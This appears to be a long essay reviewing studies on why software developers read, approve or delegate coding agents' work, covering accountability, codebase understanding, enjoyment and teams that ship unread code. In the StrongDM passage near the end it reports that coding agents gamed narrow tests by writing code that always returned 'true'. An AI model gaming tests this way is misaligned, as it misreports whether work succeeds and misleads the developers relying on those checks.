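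Suppose a developer merges 200 agent changes a year, spends half an hour reading each one, and catches half of the serious mistakes. If one change in 50 contains such a mistake, 100 hours of reading a year prevent two failures. If a much better agent makes a serious mistake in only one change in 5,000, the same 100 hours a year prevent one failure every 50 years. The developer is equally accountable in both cases, but reading everything is sensible in the first and hard to justify in the second. Changes to the payment code might still be worth reading, because a single failure there could affect thousands of customers. The four engineers already review riskier changes more thoroughly.

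So the case for reading every line depends on how often agents go wrong, and it would no longer hold if they became good enough. Someone would still have to decide to release the code and answer for it, unless companies changed their rules. Farrag and Saber take their sense of accountability from the governance scholar Mark Bovens, and it includes an obligation to explain and justify what one did to people who can question it. A head of engineering can meet that obligation by describing how the team checks its work. The developer who approved the retry limit will face more specific questions, such as why the code treated a missing reply as a failed payment, and "the tests passed" would be a poor answer. To give a better answer, the developer must have known about that decision before the release. That requires some part in the design or the review, but much less than directing every step.

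## The third reason: someone has to understand the codebase

Even a developer who will never be held responsible for the payment code may need to know how it works. A manager may want a change next month, the payment service may fail at night, or another team may want to connect its software to the service. Developers who give this reason doubt they could help in these situations if an agent had written the code and they had only approved it.

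One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I read every single line. I approve every single line," because coworkers who have to decide in meetings how to connect other software to the code "rely on you knowing exactly how this code works". Another, whose understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level", spent quite a while working out such code when they wanted to change something as small as a font size. A third compared code to handwriting, because people read their own much faster than anyone else's.

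In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, published in May 2026, 12 of 21 engineers feared that their own understanding of the codebase would erode, nearly as many as the 13 who worried about subtle bugs. Twenty of the 21 had programmed for at least eight years, so the fear isn't limited to beginners. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) reports similar concerns from ten engineers in their first year of work and ten senior ones. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes work without the agent to understand a problem or practise a skill.

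Despite the fear, most developers don't want to supervise every step. Of the 21 engineers, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

### Naur's idea of a program as a theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge in a 1985 essay, "Programming as Theory Building". He held that a program consists of both its text and a "theory" in the minds of the people who built it. Storey (2026), who studies software teams at the University of Victoria in Canada, summarises this theory as knowledge of what the program does, how it carries out the developers' intentions and how people can change it over time.

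Suppose the bank blocks any shop that sends more than five requests a minute about the same order. The shop's fraud check already uses two, so the payment code may try three times at most. The code contains the number 3 but not the reason for it. If a manager asks for six attempts, a developer who knows the reason will object, but one who doesn't will make the change and get the shop blocked at the next outage.

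Someone should write the reason in a comment next to the number. But Naur thought that documentation could never hold the whole theory, because later changes raise questions its writers didn't anticipate. If the shop adds a second fraud check that also uses two requests, the payment code can try only once. A developer who understands the limit will see this, but documentation written before the second check existed wouldn't mention it.

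Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had built and another took over to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had full documentation and could ask the first for advice. Even so, some of its proposals ignored what the compiler's design already offered and added patches that would have spoiled that design. The original builders saw this at once. Naur concluded that managers had to stop thinking of the programmer as "an easily replaceable component", a phrase Feng and colleagues quote at the start of their paper.

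On this view, a program can keep running after its theory is lost. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar calls such a program dead, because nobody understands why it works or how to develop it further. If an agent writes the retry limit and the developer only glances at the diff, perhaps nobody has the theory of it, whereas a colleague who wrote it would.

Naur argued from a few cases in human teams, so experiments are needed to show how much theory a person builds by directing an agent and reading its output.

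### What "cognitive debt" adds

In a February 2026 blog post, Storey wrote about "cognitive debt". The name plays on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Storey had taught a course in which student teams built software products quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

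*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. This makes Naur's idea more practical. Not knowing how some code works is harmless if nobody will ever need to change it, or if a teammate knows. For example, if one person on a team of six understands the payment service, the team has no problem until that person leaves.

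The newer discussion is also about speed. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey accepts that developers have always worked with code they only partly understood, but argues that writing even messy code by hand forces a person to form some idea of how it works. With AI, the codebase can grow faster than the team's knowledge of it, and nobody may notice because the code works and the tests pass.

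The evidence for this is mostly personal accounts. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources by practitioners, who reported harder debugging and knowledge scattered across the team. The researchers deliberately didn't count how common each experience was, and many of the accounts they found were replies to Storey's post. Storey's student team is a single case, and rushed student teams also got stuck before AI coding tools existed.

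### How much people understand of code that AI wrote

Several experiments have compared people's understanding after working with and without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

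The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI and wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, an important skill for anyone who supervises an agent. The researchers attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them on their own. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

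Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the keenest learners may have asked more questions. Still, the results suggest that a person can let AI write code and understand it well.

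Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than chat assistants, because composing questions at least makes people think about the task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, though with 54 students rather than professionals. The students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group had an agent that edited the code for them. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

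The researchers then asked the students about their own programs. When shown two pieces of code that did the same thing, agent users picked out their own 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 96% for chatbot users. This mostly tests memory, and developers can usually look at the code. More worryingly, agent users could say what a piece of their code was for only 63% of the time, compared with 86% for chatbot users. But both groups predicted about equally well how the game would behave if someone changed the code (74% and 75%). The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves.

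Finally, all the students had to extend their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, agent users were helped by starting with better code but held back by understanding it less, and over this one short task the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 participants, including students, academics and some professional developers. Each participant wrote one small piece of Java code by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third piece, they only read a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them.

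| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than unfamiliar code. The assistant also cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. That saving far exceeds the 30 seconds of extra searching for errors, but participants missed 20% of the errors in code written with AI and only 11.5% in their own. In payment code, the harm from one missed error could far outweigh the ten minutes saved. People who copied more from the assistant and put less of the task into their own words were also slower to find errors.

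These tasks were small, and the participants searched for errors in the same session. The results can't show what would happen in a large system six months later, when people would also have forgotten much of the code they wrote by hand.

Participants who told Oertel and colleagues that they understood their code better found errors faster, and people in Balepur and colleagues' study who felt they understood more scored higher. These results give some reason to doubt Storey's suggestion that cognitive debt stays hidden partly because relying on AI makes people overconfident. Individuals may have a fair idea of what they don't know about code they have just produced, though a whole team could still lose track over months.

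### Learning a library and keeping up with a codebase

Programming skill and knowledge of a particular codebase are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence on long-term effects is about skill. Someone who never learned how Trio handles errors, for example, will miss error-handling mistakes in every project that uses it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports on 10,419 users of a programming contest website between 2018 and 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those linked to elite competitions. The study was observational, so other differences between users might explain the pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI and flat or reduced ability without it, but does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

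A developer who has worked on the payment service for five years, by contrast, already has the skills and knows why most of the code is the way it is. An agent's six-line change doesn't reduce those skills or that knowledge, and the developer can learn the little it adds by reading the diff.

Such changes become a problem when they pile up. Suppose a team used to merge ten changes a week to the service, and one developer had time to study them all properly. With agents, the team merges 40. If the developer has no more time to read them, 300 changes will have gone unstudied after ten weeks, and the developer's knowledge of the service will be increasingly out of date. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had this problem too, and one complained that the "volume of code is so high".

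The closest experiment to this situation is *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 graduate students added two features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they did no better on questions about the codebase. By then they had already spent up to half an hour in the code, which alone should have helped them understand it better. Copilot may therefore have reduced their understanding enough to cancel that gain, or 15 people may be too few to show a difference. The students were also new to this codebase, unlike the five-year veteran.

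None of these experiments followed professionals for months in a codebase they already knew. There is fairly good evidence that delegation slows the learning of new skills. It could plausibly also weaken experienced developers' understanding of familiar code, and many of them say they have felt this happen, but none of these studies measured it.

The two problems may be connected. Feng and colleagues found that senior engineers relied on instincts they had acquired before AI, while juniors often relied too heavily on the agent in unfamiliar areas. Veterans may be able to keep up with a large amount of agent-written code because they spent years writing code by hand. A team that relies on them needs a way to train their successors.

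### Developers already work on code they did not write

One objection is that most developers didn't write most of the code they maintain. They inherit old systems, take over from colleagues who have left, and use libraries without reading them. Reading someone else's code is slow whether a person or a machine wrote it.

This objection defeats the strongest version of the argument, that each developer must understand every line. A large company couldn't follow such a rule, and Storey doesn't propose one. A team needs enough shared understanding to change its software safely, and each member needs to know whom to ask. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues also suggests that a developer who described a task to an AI and checked the result should understand that code better than code they have never seen.

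A colleague who wrote the code can usually explain it. If that colleague has left, the team has to work out the reasons for the code by reading it. A team that merges agents' code without studying it creates the same problem with new code. Teams can rely on libraries they haven't studied because the maintainers understand them and many other users test them, but nobody outside an online shop will understand its payment service.

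Supporters of agents can reply that an agent will explain any code at any hour, as often as the developer likes. That is an advantage over colleagues. An agent can read the payment code, correctly explain that it stops after three attempts, and list the other parts of the shop that call it. For a developer who has to find a fault at night, this may be more useful than a dim memory of having written the code.

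Explaining why the limit is three is harder. The agent may find the reason faster than any person if the bank's rule is in a document it can open. But if the rule came up only in a phone call, the agent can only guess. A plausible guess, such as that three attempts is common practice, might persuade the developer that a fourth would be harmless. Storey calls such missing records of goals and reasons "intent debt", and Osmani, in *The Intent Debt* (2026), considers it the one kind of debt that agents can't clear for a team. Agents need these reasons too, which gives developers a new incentive to write them down.

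Commenters likewise told Storey that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation should prevent any loss of knowledge. In *cognitive debt revisited* (2026), Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to slow themselves down for their understanding to keep up.

An explanation also helps only if someone asks for it and takes it in. Storey therefore warns teams against letting AI produce explanations that nobody works through, since these make a team appear to understand code that it doesn't. The two people who did best in Shen and Tamkin's study had asked the assistant about its code straight away. Asking these questions takes time, so a developer who always does it gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

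### Understanding does not always require approval

Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Sometimes that understanding can come after the change ships. A developer who needs to know the retry code for next month's work could let the agent merge it today and study it on Friday. But someone who has to explain the code at a meeting this afternoon, or who might get a call about it tonight, can't leave it until Friday.

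The practical reason to require approval first is that a developer who puts off reading the code until Friday might never do it. Required approval sets a deadline, but the developer can meet it without learning much. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students using agents averaged 62% on the comprehension questions if they let changes through automatically, 66% if they accepted all the files with one click, and 78% if they accepted each file separately. The last group also knew more about web programming to begin with, and the groups were small, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, it makes sense that approval would help understanding only as far as people read the changes.

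A team could check understanding more directly by asking the developer, before a release, to explain to a colleague what happens when the bank doesn't reply, and why. Unlike a click on "approve", this would test what the developer will need to know in the meeting or during the outage. The colleague would learn it too.

### If agents also do the maintenance

Developers lose understanding of the codebase mainly because of human limits. They learn less from code they didn't write, and they have limited time to read it. A better agent may explain itself more clearly and write simpler code, but it will probably also write more code and give developers fewer reasons to read it. Research on automation has described this problem since the 1980s, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job takes away the practice people need to step in when the machine fails.

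Whether the loss of understanding matters depends on what people still have to do. Most of the reasons for knowing the payment code assume that a person will repair or extend it. If agents did that work as reliably as a trusted colleague, developers would no longer need to know every line for maintenance. Haldar describes abstraction, hiding details behind something simpler, as a licence to forget. People can drive cars and use bank accounts without knowing how they work because mechanics and bankers know. The question is whether agents could fill that role for a codebase.

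Some evidence suggests that agents could manage without code that suits human readers. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 33 tasks on matched pairs of codebases, one cleaner than the other. Agents completed the tasks about equally often in both, but in the cleaner versions they made about a third fewer returns to files they had already edited. So a messy codebase seems to create more work for agents without making them much less likely to finish, at least on single tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the mess would build up over years of maintenance by agents alone. Storey already lists AI agents among the places where a system's theory resides, along with people, documents, tests and conversations.

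People would still have to know what the software is supposed to do and what they have promised others about it. Someone at the shop has to decide whether to risk losing a sale or charging a customer twice, and remember that decision when the bank changes its rules. This is part of what Naur meant by a theory, but a person can know it without reading the code. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the agent users were the worst at recognising their own code but no worse than the others at predicting what their game would do, which is roughly the division of knowledge such a future would require.

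The difficulty comes before agents are that reliable. If an agent fixes 99 of 100 faults in the payment service, the developer has to fix the remaining one, which is probably the hardest, without having practiced on the others. It may therefore be worth having people fix some of the easy faults, even though the agent would be faster.

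## The fourth reason: developers enjoy programming and see it as who they are

Some developers would keep fixing easy bugs even if they didn't need the practice, because they enjoy the work. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, one Microsoft developer explained why they would not let AI turn a design into code: "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming". The researchers placed this answer at level 2, where AI only makes suggestions. The developer did not complain about the quality of AI's code, so better code would presumably not change their mind.

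Developers who enjoy programming often also see it as part of who they are. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) defines professional identity as the skills, values, experiences and other attributes by which people define themselves in a professional role. Someone who has spent 20 years getting good at programming, and whose colleagues know them for it, may lose part of that identity as well as something they enjoy when an agent takes over.

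Wanting to keep work they enjoy is a legitimate reason for developers to keep control over agents. People choose an occupation partly for the daily work, and employers benefit from staff who care about what they do. *To Copilot and Beyond* refers to Hackman and Oldham's work-design theory, in which people find their jobs more meaningful when they complete a recognisable piece of work and have a say in how they do it.

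But other people have less cause to agree with this reason. Customers who can't pay because the payment service is broken don't benefit from the developer's enjoyment of fixing it. Hardly anyone would object to a developer making a two-minute change by hand. But if an agent could finish a job this afternoon and the developer would need until next week, the developer is asking the employer to pay for the extra time because the developer prefers to do the work.

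### The line between craft and overhead

*To Copilot and Beyond* describes a pattern of "bounded delegation" in the answers of 860 Microsoft developers. The developers wanted AI to take over "the assembly work surrounding their craft, never the craft itself".

Developers have plenty of assembly work, since they spend only about a tenth of their day writing code. Half of the 353 who wrote substantial answers about development wanted help with technical debt, such as moving old code to a newer framework. Of the 155 who did so about quality and risk, 45% wanted AI to generate tests for changed code, a job one of them called "tedious". Of the 157 who wrote about documentation, learning and communication, 46% wanted AI to keep documentation in step with the code.

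Developers wanted to keep making design decisions, mentoring colleagues and writing in their own voice. In the online shop, an agent might collect the logs from last night's outage, write tests for the retry limit and update the instructions for support staff. The developer would decide what the shop should do when the bank doesn't reply.

The researchers say developers set these limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The researchers expect some of the limits to change as tools become more reliable, but not those that reflect what developers want to decide for themselves.

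The evidence that developers keep control because they enjoy programming is weaker than the word "craft" suggests, because most of the answers the researchers quote are about judgment and accountability. One developer wanted AI never to make a final decision because "this is the part that people should be accountable for". That is the second reason for keeping control, and it doesn't depend on enjoying programming.

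Sergeyuk and colleagues measured enjoyment more directly in a survey of 481 programmers about five activities (summarised in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026). For each activity, programmers who enjoyed it more tended to be less willing to delegate it, and the link was statistically clear for four of them. Programmers enjoyed implementing new features most and were least willing to delegate it. They were happiest to give up writing tests and documents, which they enjoyed least. Enjoyment isn't the only possible explanation, because people may also enjoy what they are good at and notice AI's mistakes there more easily.

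If these programmers are typical, a tool that mainly writes code takes over the part of the day that developers like best and leaves them the rest. But developers who enjoy coding don't always insist on keeping control. Another Microsoft developer in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues was willing to let AI work with minimal human involvement, explaining, "As much as I love coding, there is simply too much work to do".

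### Preferences without an engineering argument

Ververs and colleagues looked for preferences of this kind in 154 answers about how people would like to work with an agent. Many answers were phrased as wishes, but most of those wishes had an engineering reason, such as wanting to understand the code. The researchers set apart the 14 cases that expressed only a personal preference. Six were about how satisfying the work was with an agent. Two people wanted to be the one who makes the software, two wanted to direct the work, and one was afraid of becoming too dependent. The other three wanted to be less involved.

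One respondent wrote, "I like to be a developer, and I see software as craftsmanship", and wondered what their value would be if they only defined tasks. They still had to read and judge the agent's code, but this work "quickly gets boring, repetitive", until they were only approving whatever the agent reported as working. The boredom is also a practical problem, because the first three reasons all depend on someone reviewing the agent's work attentively, and a bored reviewer will probably be less attentive.

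A respondent who had been coding for almost 30 years felt the opposite and wrote, "I never want to write a single line again." Another wanted the agent to do everything so that they could be "freed from the shackles of my screens". The kind of work developers like can therefore lead them to give up control as well as to keep it. Fewer than 14 of the 154 answers support keeping control for this reason.

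Another respondent still found coding satisfying when the agent did the typing, because they had worked out the goal without its help. "This gives me the satisfaction of coding too", they wrote.

These numbers are rough. An AI agent applied most of the labels, and the researchers later made the preference labels stricter because they had come up too often. The researchers wanted to find out which views exist and had little interest in how common each one is.

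### What developers lose when an agent writes the code

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 employees of a 1,200-person Danish company that makes software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields. The interviews averaged 50 minutes and took place about a year after the company began promoting AI. They use the term "craft identity disruption" for what people experience when AI takes over the activities that had defined them professionally. They also recorded who found the work less meaningful or satisfying.

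| Role | Craft identity disrupted | Less meaning or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Architects | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Testers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Senior managers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

One engineer said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", but now they prompted an AI and read what it wrote. Another had taken pride in using keyboard shortcuts well and finding their way around the codebase, but these skills, which they had worked hard on, no longer mattered much. A third said the finished product felt like "something I didn't make anymore".

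Mali and colleagues describe a theory of psychological ownership that helps explain that last remark. People come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and putting something of themselves into it. A developer does all three on a small scale when writing the retry limit by hand, but does very little of any of them when glancing at the agent's diff and approving it.

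The ten-out-of-ten figure measures how common the experience was among these engineers, not how strong it was, because a single remark was enough to count. The study was designed to find negative psychological effects, and the interviewers asked people directly how they felt about the change. Of the 21 interviewees, 19 had at least ten years in the industry, so they had built their careers before these tools existed.

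The contrast between roles is harder to attribute to the interview questions, though it rests on only three testers and three architects. One tester, whose job was already to check things, liked working with AI because it found gaps in her tests and complemented her own effort. Melegati argues that role should affect how people adapt to AI, and points to evidence that software professionals look down on testing. In a survey of 220 of them in four countries, a major drawback of a testing career was being seen as "a second-class citizen". As agents write more of the code, developers spend more of their time checking it, and their job becomes more like testing, which many of them never wanted to do. Melegati offers a research plan and no new data, but the Danish interviews fit the argument.

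These engineers still used AI despite their sense of loss, and Alami and colleagues found little opposition to it. The engineer who used to be someone "who writes code" was among the three heaviest users in the study, letting AI carry out several steps between human checks. This engineer also began each day by coding by hand for a while, on the principle that "if you don't use it, you lose it". Others set time aside for the same purpose. They said this maintained their skills, but it also preserves a little of the work they had enjoyed.

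Developers who enjoy writing code have a good reason not to let an agent write it, but enjoyment is a poor explanation for why someone who lets the agent write everything still insists on approving the result, since few people review code for pleasure. A test manager at the Danish company feared a future of "basically reviewing stuff, which nobody likes". Identity explains the insistence on approval better. A developer who sees the payment service as their own work may want to decide how it behaves, even if an agent writes the code. The developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues were less willing to give up decisions on tasks they identified with.

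### Programming with AI and without it

Between June and September 2026, Mali and colleagues asked people to rate 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Their main analysis covers 48 people with experience of both, of whom 33 were software engineers and the rest students, researchers or teachers. These are some of the average ratings:

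| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I control the design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I get so absorbed that I don't notice time passing | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what some code is meant to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I restructure existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 |

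All of these differences except the last are statistically clear. People reported restructuring code, fixing bugs and even writing large blocks of original code about as much as before. The larger changes were in the experience around that work.

Losing absorption in the work may reduce developers' enjoyment the most. Psychologists call this absorption "flow" and associate it with happiness, and it has long been common in programming. In an older survey that the researchers cite, about 73% of 684 open-source developers said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. The researchers suggest that AI interrupts flow because it works alone for seconds, minutes or hours while the developer waits or turns to something else.

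The difference was larger for experienced people. Averaged over all 26 statements, with the unfavourable ones reversed, programming with AI scored 0.64 points lower than programming without it among the 34 people with at least five years' experience, and 0.10 points lower among the 14 with less. The experienced group may have lost more, and may also have found it harder to adjust, since Melegati notes that professional identity is easier to change early in a career. Or they may remember programming without AI too fondly. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little experience of it to miss.

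The survey also didn't define "programming with AI", so some people may have been thinking of chat assistants or autocomplete rather than coding agents. It had no direct question about enjoyment either, and a developer who spends less time in deep focus could still be happier because the work gets done sooner.

### Why many developers enjoy working with agents

Many developers do say they are happier with agents. Huang and colleagues asked their 99 survey respondents how much they had enjoyed developing software with agents on a recent task, compared with working without them. The average was 5.1 on a scale where 6 meant "extremely pleased". One respondent said it was "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Another, who was on disability after a career of more than 25 years, could code again thanks to agents.

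These answers are compatible with the regrets of the Danish engineers, partly because people enjoy different things about programming. An agent pleases developers who like making things, because the shop stops flooding the bank with requests sooner, but it leaves less to do for those who like writing code and enjoy working out the loop. The same person can have both reactions. One architect at the Danish company was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, yet complained that AI was taking away the fun parts and that he was now "just a prompt monkey".

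The developers surveyed by Huang and colleagues also hadn't given up control. The researchers conclude that experienced developers enjoy using agents as long as they remain in charge, and many respondents discussed ideas with the agents. A score of 5.1 for working that way doesn't show that these developers would enjoy typing one sentence and receiving a finished product. They had kept much of the design work, which some of them may enjoy most.

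The results also depend on who answered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, which favours people who like AI, is less suitable for studying feelings about agents. Any survey of agent users also leaves out people who refuse to use them. Mali and colleagues separately analysed responses from nine people who had never programmed with AI. The nine rated programming without AI the same as the users did (3.76 on average) but expected programming with AI to be much worse, at 2.50 compared with the users' 3.27. They were guessing, though the same dislike may be why they had never tried it.

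Leaving out developers who refuse to use agents probably doesn't change the average much today. According to JetBrains, one in ten professional developers don't use agents at work every week. If they all gave a score of 2 and the rest enjoyed agents as much as Huang and colleagues' respondents, the average would fall only from 5.1 to 4.8. The greater problem is that developers active on AI projects are probably keener on agents than the typical user, who may have started using them because an employer asked. Even if the average is high, a developer who would score 2 still has just as good a reason to keep doing the work.

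### Whether developers understate their enjoyment

Enjoyment may influence developers more often than they mention it, though none of these studies tested this hypothesis. It is plausible because developers usually have to justify how they work to the people paying for the result. A manager will take a warning about maintainability more seriously than "I would miss writing it", which may sound like asking the employer to pay for the developer's enjoyment.

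How researchers ask seems to affect whether developers mention their feelings. Ververs and colleagues described two styles of working with an agent and asked people which they would want, when and why. The descriptions mentioned inspecting results, paying attention and avoiding misunderstandings, but not enjoyment, and few people brought it up. When Alami and colleagues asked engineers how they felt, all ten described some loss. However, the studies had different participants, and a long interview gives people more room to discuss feelings than a text box at the end of a questionnaire.

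Developers also seem to find the subject awkward. When the researchers showed their findings to the Danish interviewees, one engineer said some of them had come up "in the corridors and during lunches, but we never openly confronted them". He may have meant other findings, such as anxiety about being accountable for AI's work. A respondent to Ververs and colleagues wanted to do some tasks alone "without being judged for working slower than with an agent", and said this was because they needed to maintain their skills. Sergeyuk and colleagues asked about enjoyment and delegation separately, so the link they found between the two did not depend on anyone offering enjoyment as an excuse.

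Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. The survey by Ververs and colleagues was anonymous, so respondents could have admitted to a mere preference without repercussions, but few did. The Danish engineers spoke openly of their loss even though the director of the company's AI programme had recruited them and knew who was taking part. Many developers also give agents freedom on prototypes, which is hard to explain under the hypothesis because prototypes are often more fun to write than production code.

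Researchers could test whether developers leave out enjoyment when they explain why they keep control. They could ask some developers about themselves and others about their colleagues, since people have less reason to protect a colleague's reputation than their own. If enjoyment came up much more often in the answers about colleagues, that would suggest developers underreport it in themselves, although some might be misjudging their colleagues.

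## The opposing view: developers who do hand over whole tasks

Some experienced developers no longer read most of the code their agents write or approve each change before it takes effect. They argue that people read code only to find out whether software works and will keep working, and that there are now better ways to find out.

In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 26% of the answers went beyond level 3, where AI may do the work but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off. Developers wanted only a veto in 10% of the answers and accepted full automation in 16%. One developer who accepted full automation, and who was very experienced with AI and comfortable with risk, wrote, "Development in general should be taken over by AI". This developer thought the work wouldn't need much oversight if a person could "correctly word out what needs to be done". Another, quoted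 earlier, loved coding but had too much to do.

Each answer covers one kind of work, so a developer can appear at several levels. One who accepted full automation for some work didn't want AI to make "final judgment calls on ambiguous or high-stakes decisions". The survey questions were also about what developers wanted over the next few years, so people who already hand over whole tasks are better evidence that it can be done.

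### Who ships code that nobody has read

Peter Steinberger read less of his agents' code than the other three engineers Ververs and colleagues studied. In his October 2025 post *Just Talk To It*, he explains that agents were writing nearly all the code for his product, a web app of about 300,000 lines with a browser extension and a mobile app. He worked alone and ran three to eight agents at once, which saved their own changes to the project. He clicked through the running app to test it, had agents write tests after each feature, and interrupted any agent that took longer than he expected. In a January 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, titled *I ship code I don't read*, he said outright that he does this.

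Steinberger was then paying OpenAI and Anthropic about $1,000 a month, so he wrote as a customer. Ververs and colleagues chose their four engineers partly because the engineers had declared no affiliation with toolmakers. Steinberger stayed heavily involved in design. For a difficult feature, he discussed the options with an agent, had it write a plan and asked a second model to improve the plan.

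*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI. In August 2025, a team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, started an internal product with the rule that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write every line. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, because other agents reviewed them. Given one prompt, Codex could reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video and merge the change. It asked a person only when a decision needed judgment.

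Lopopolo works for the company that sells Codex, but acknowledges problems. The team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop" until it automated the job, and it doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years.

StrongDM, which builds security software, has the strictest rules. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), writes that humans must neither write nor review the code. The team of three soon found that agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". So the team wrote scenarios of what users would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It also built imitations of six services that its software connects to, including Slack and Google Drive, and ran thousands of scenarios an hour against them. The team measures success by the share of runs that would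 probably satisfy the user.

Willison (2026), an outsider, confirms some of this in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. He saw the imitation services and simulated users working in October 2025, and was surprised that the team would build software for managing access permissions this way. He objected to the cost, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects instead that regulators aren't prepared for software whose code no person has reviewed. StrongDM calls the result production code and promotes its own tools alongside the story, but neither McCarthy nor Willison says how often the software has failed.

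The most extreme case is Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by asking an agent. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes its developer, Jacob Sansbury, who says that agents change the live game at least once an hour and that a player who reports a bug usually gets a fix within an hour. Spawn relies on being able to undo a broken change in 30 seconds. It spends more than $3 million a month on AI, 30 times its payroll. Sansbury has an AI product to promote, and Willison had trouble imagining this approach for software where failures matter more.

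### Checking behaviour without reading code

Willison wrote in August 2026 that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". A developer who reads the online shop's retry limit can expect the loop to stop after three attempts, but running it against a disconnected test bank confirms that it does. A scenario in which the bank takes the money but loses the reply would also show whether the shop charges the customer twice, which a reviewer could easily miss because nothing about it appears in the diff.

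But scenarios only catch problems that a person or agent thought to test for. The code's behaviour also reveals little about how easy it is to maintain. In the earlier example, an agent wrote a second function for contacting the bank, and it worked until the bank changed its rules.

Developers who don't read the code use automated checks to look for such problems. Steinberger spent about a fifth of his time having agents tidy the codebase, using tools that detect duplicated and unused code. Lopopolo's team wrote into the project that it prefers shared functions, and agents regularly search for code that departs from this preference. Geoffrey Huntley, another developer whom Willison quotes, prefers to have a program reject any change that bypasses his diagnostics library and direct the agent to use the library.

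The shop could likewise reject any code that contacts the bank without using the existing function. That rule would have stopped the duplicate, which both the tests and the reviewer missed. But somebody has to think of the rule, and often nobody will until the first duplicate has caused trouble.

### More code than people can read

Even developers who want to read all the code may not be able to. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% (140 of 202) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

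At 400 lines an hour, reading the million lines of code at OpenAI once would take roughly 2,500 hours, about as long as three people work in five months. The original team would have had no time for anything else, and it still would not have read the code that agents wrote and later replaced.

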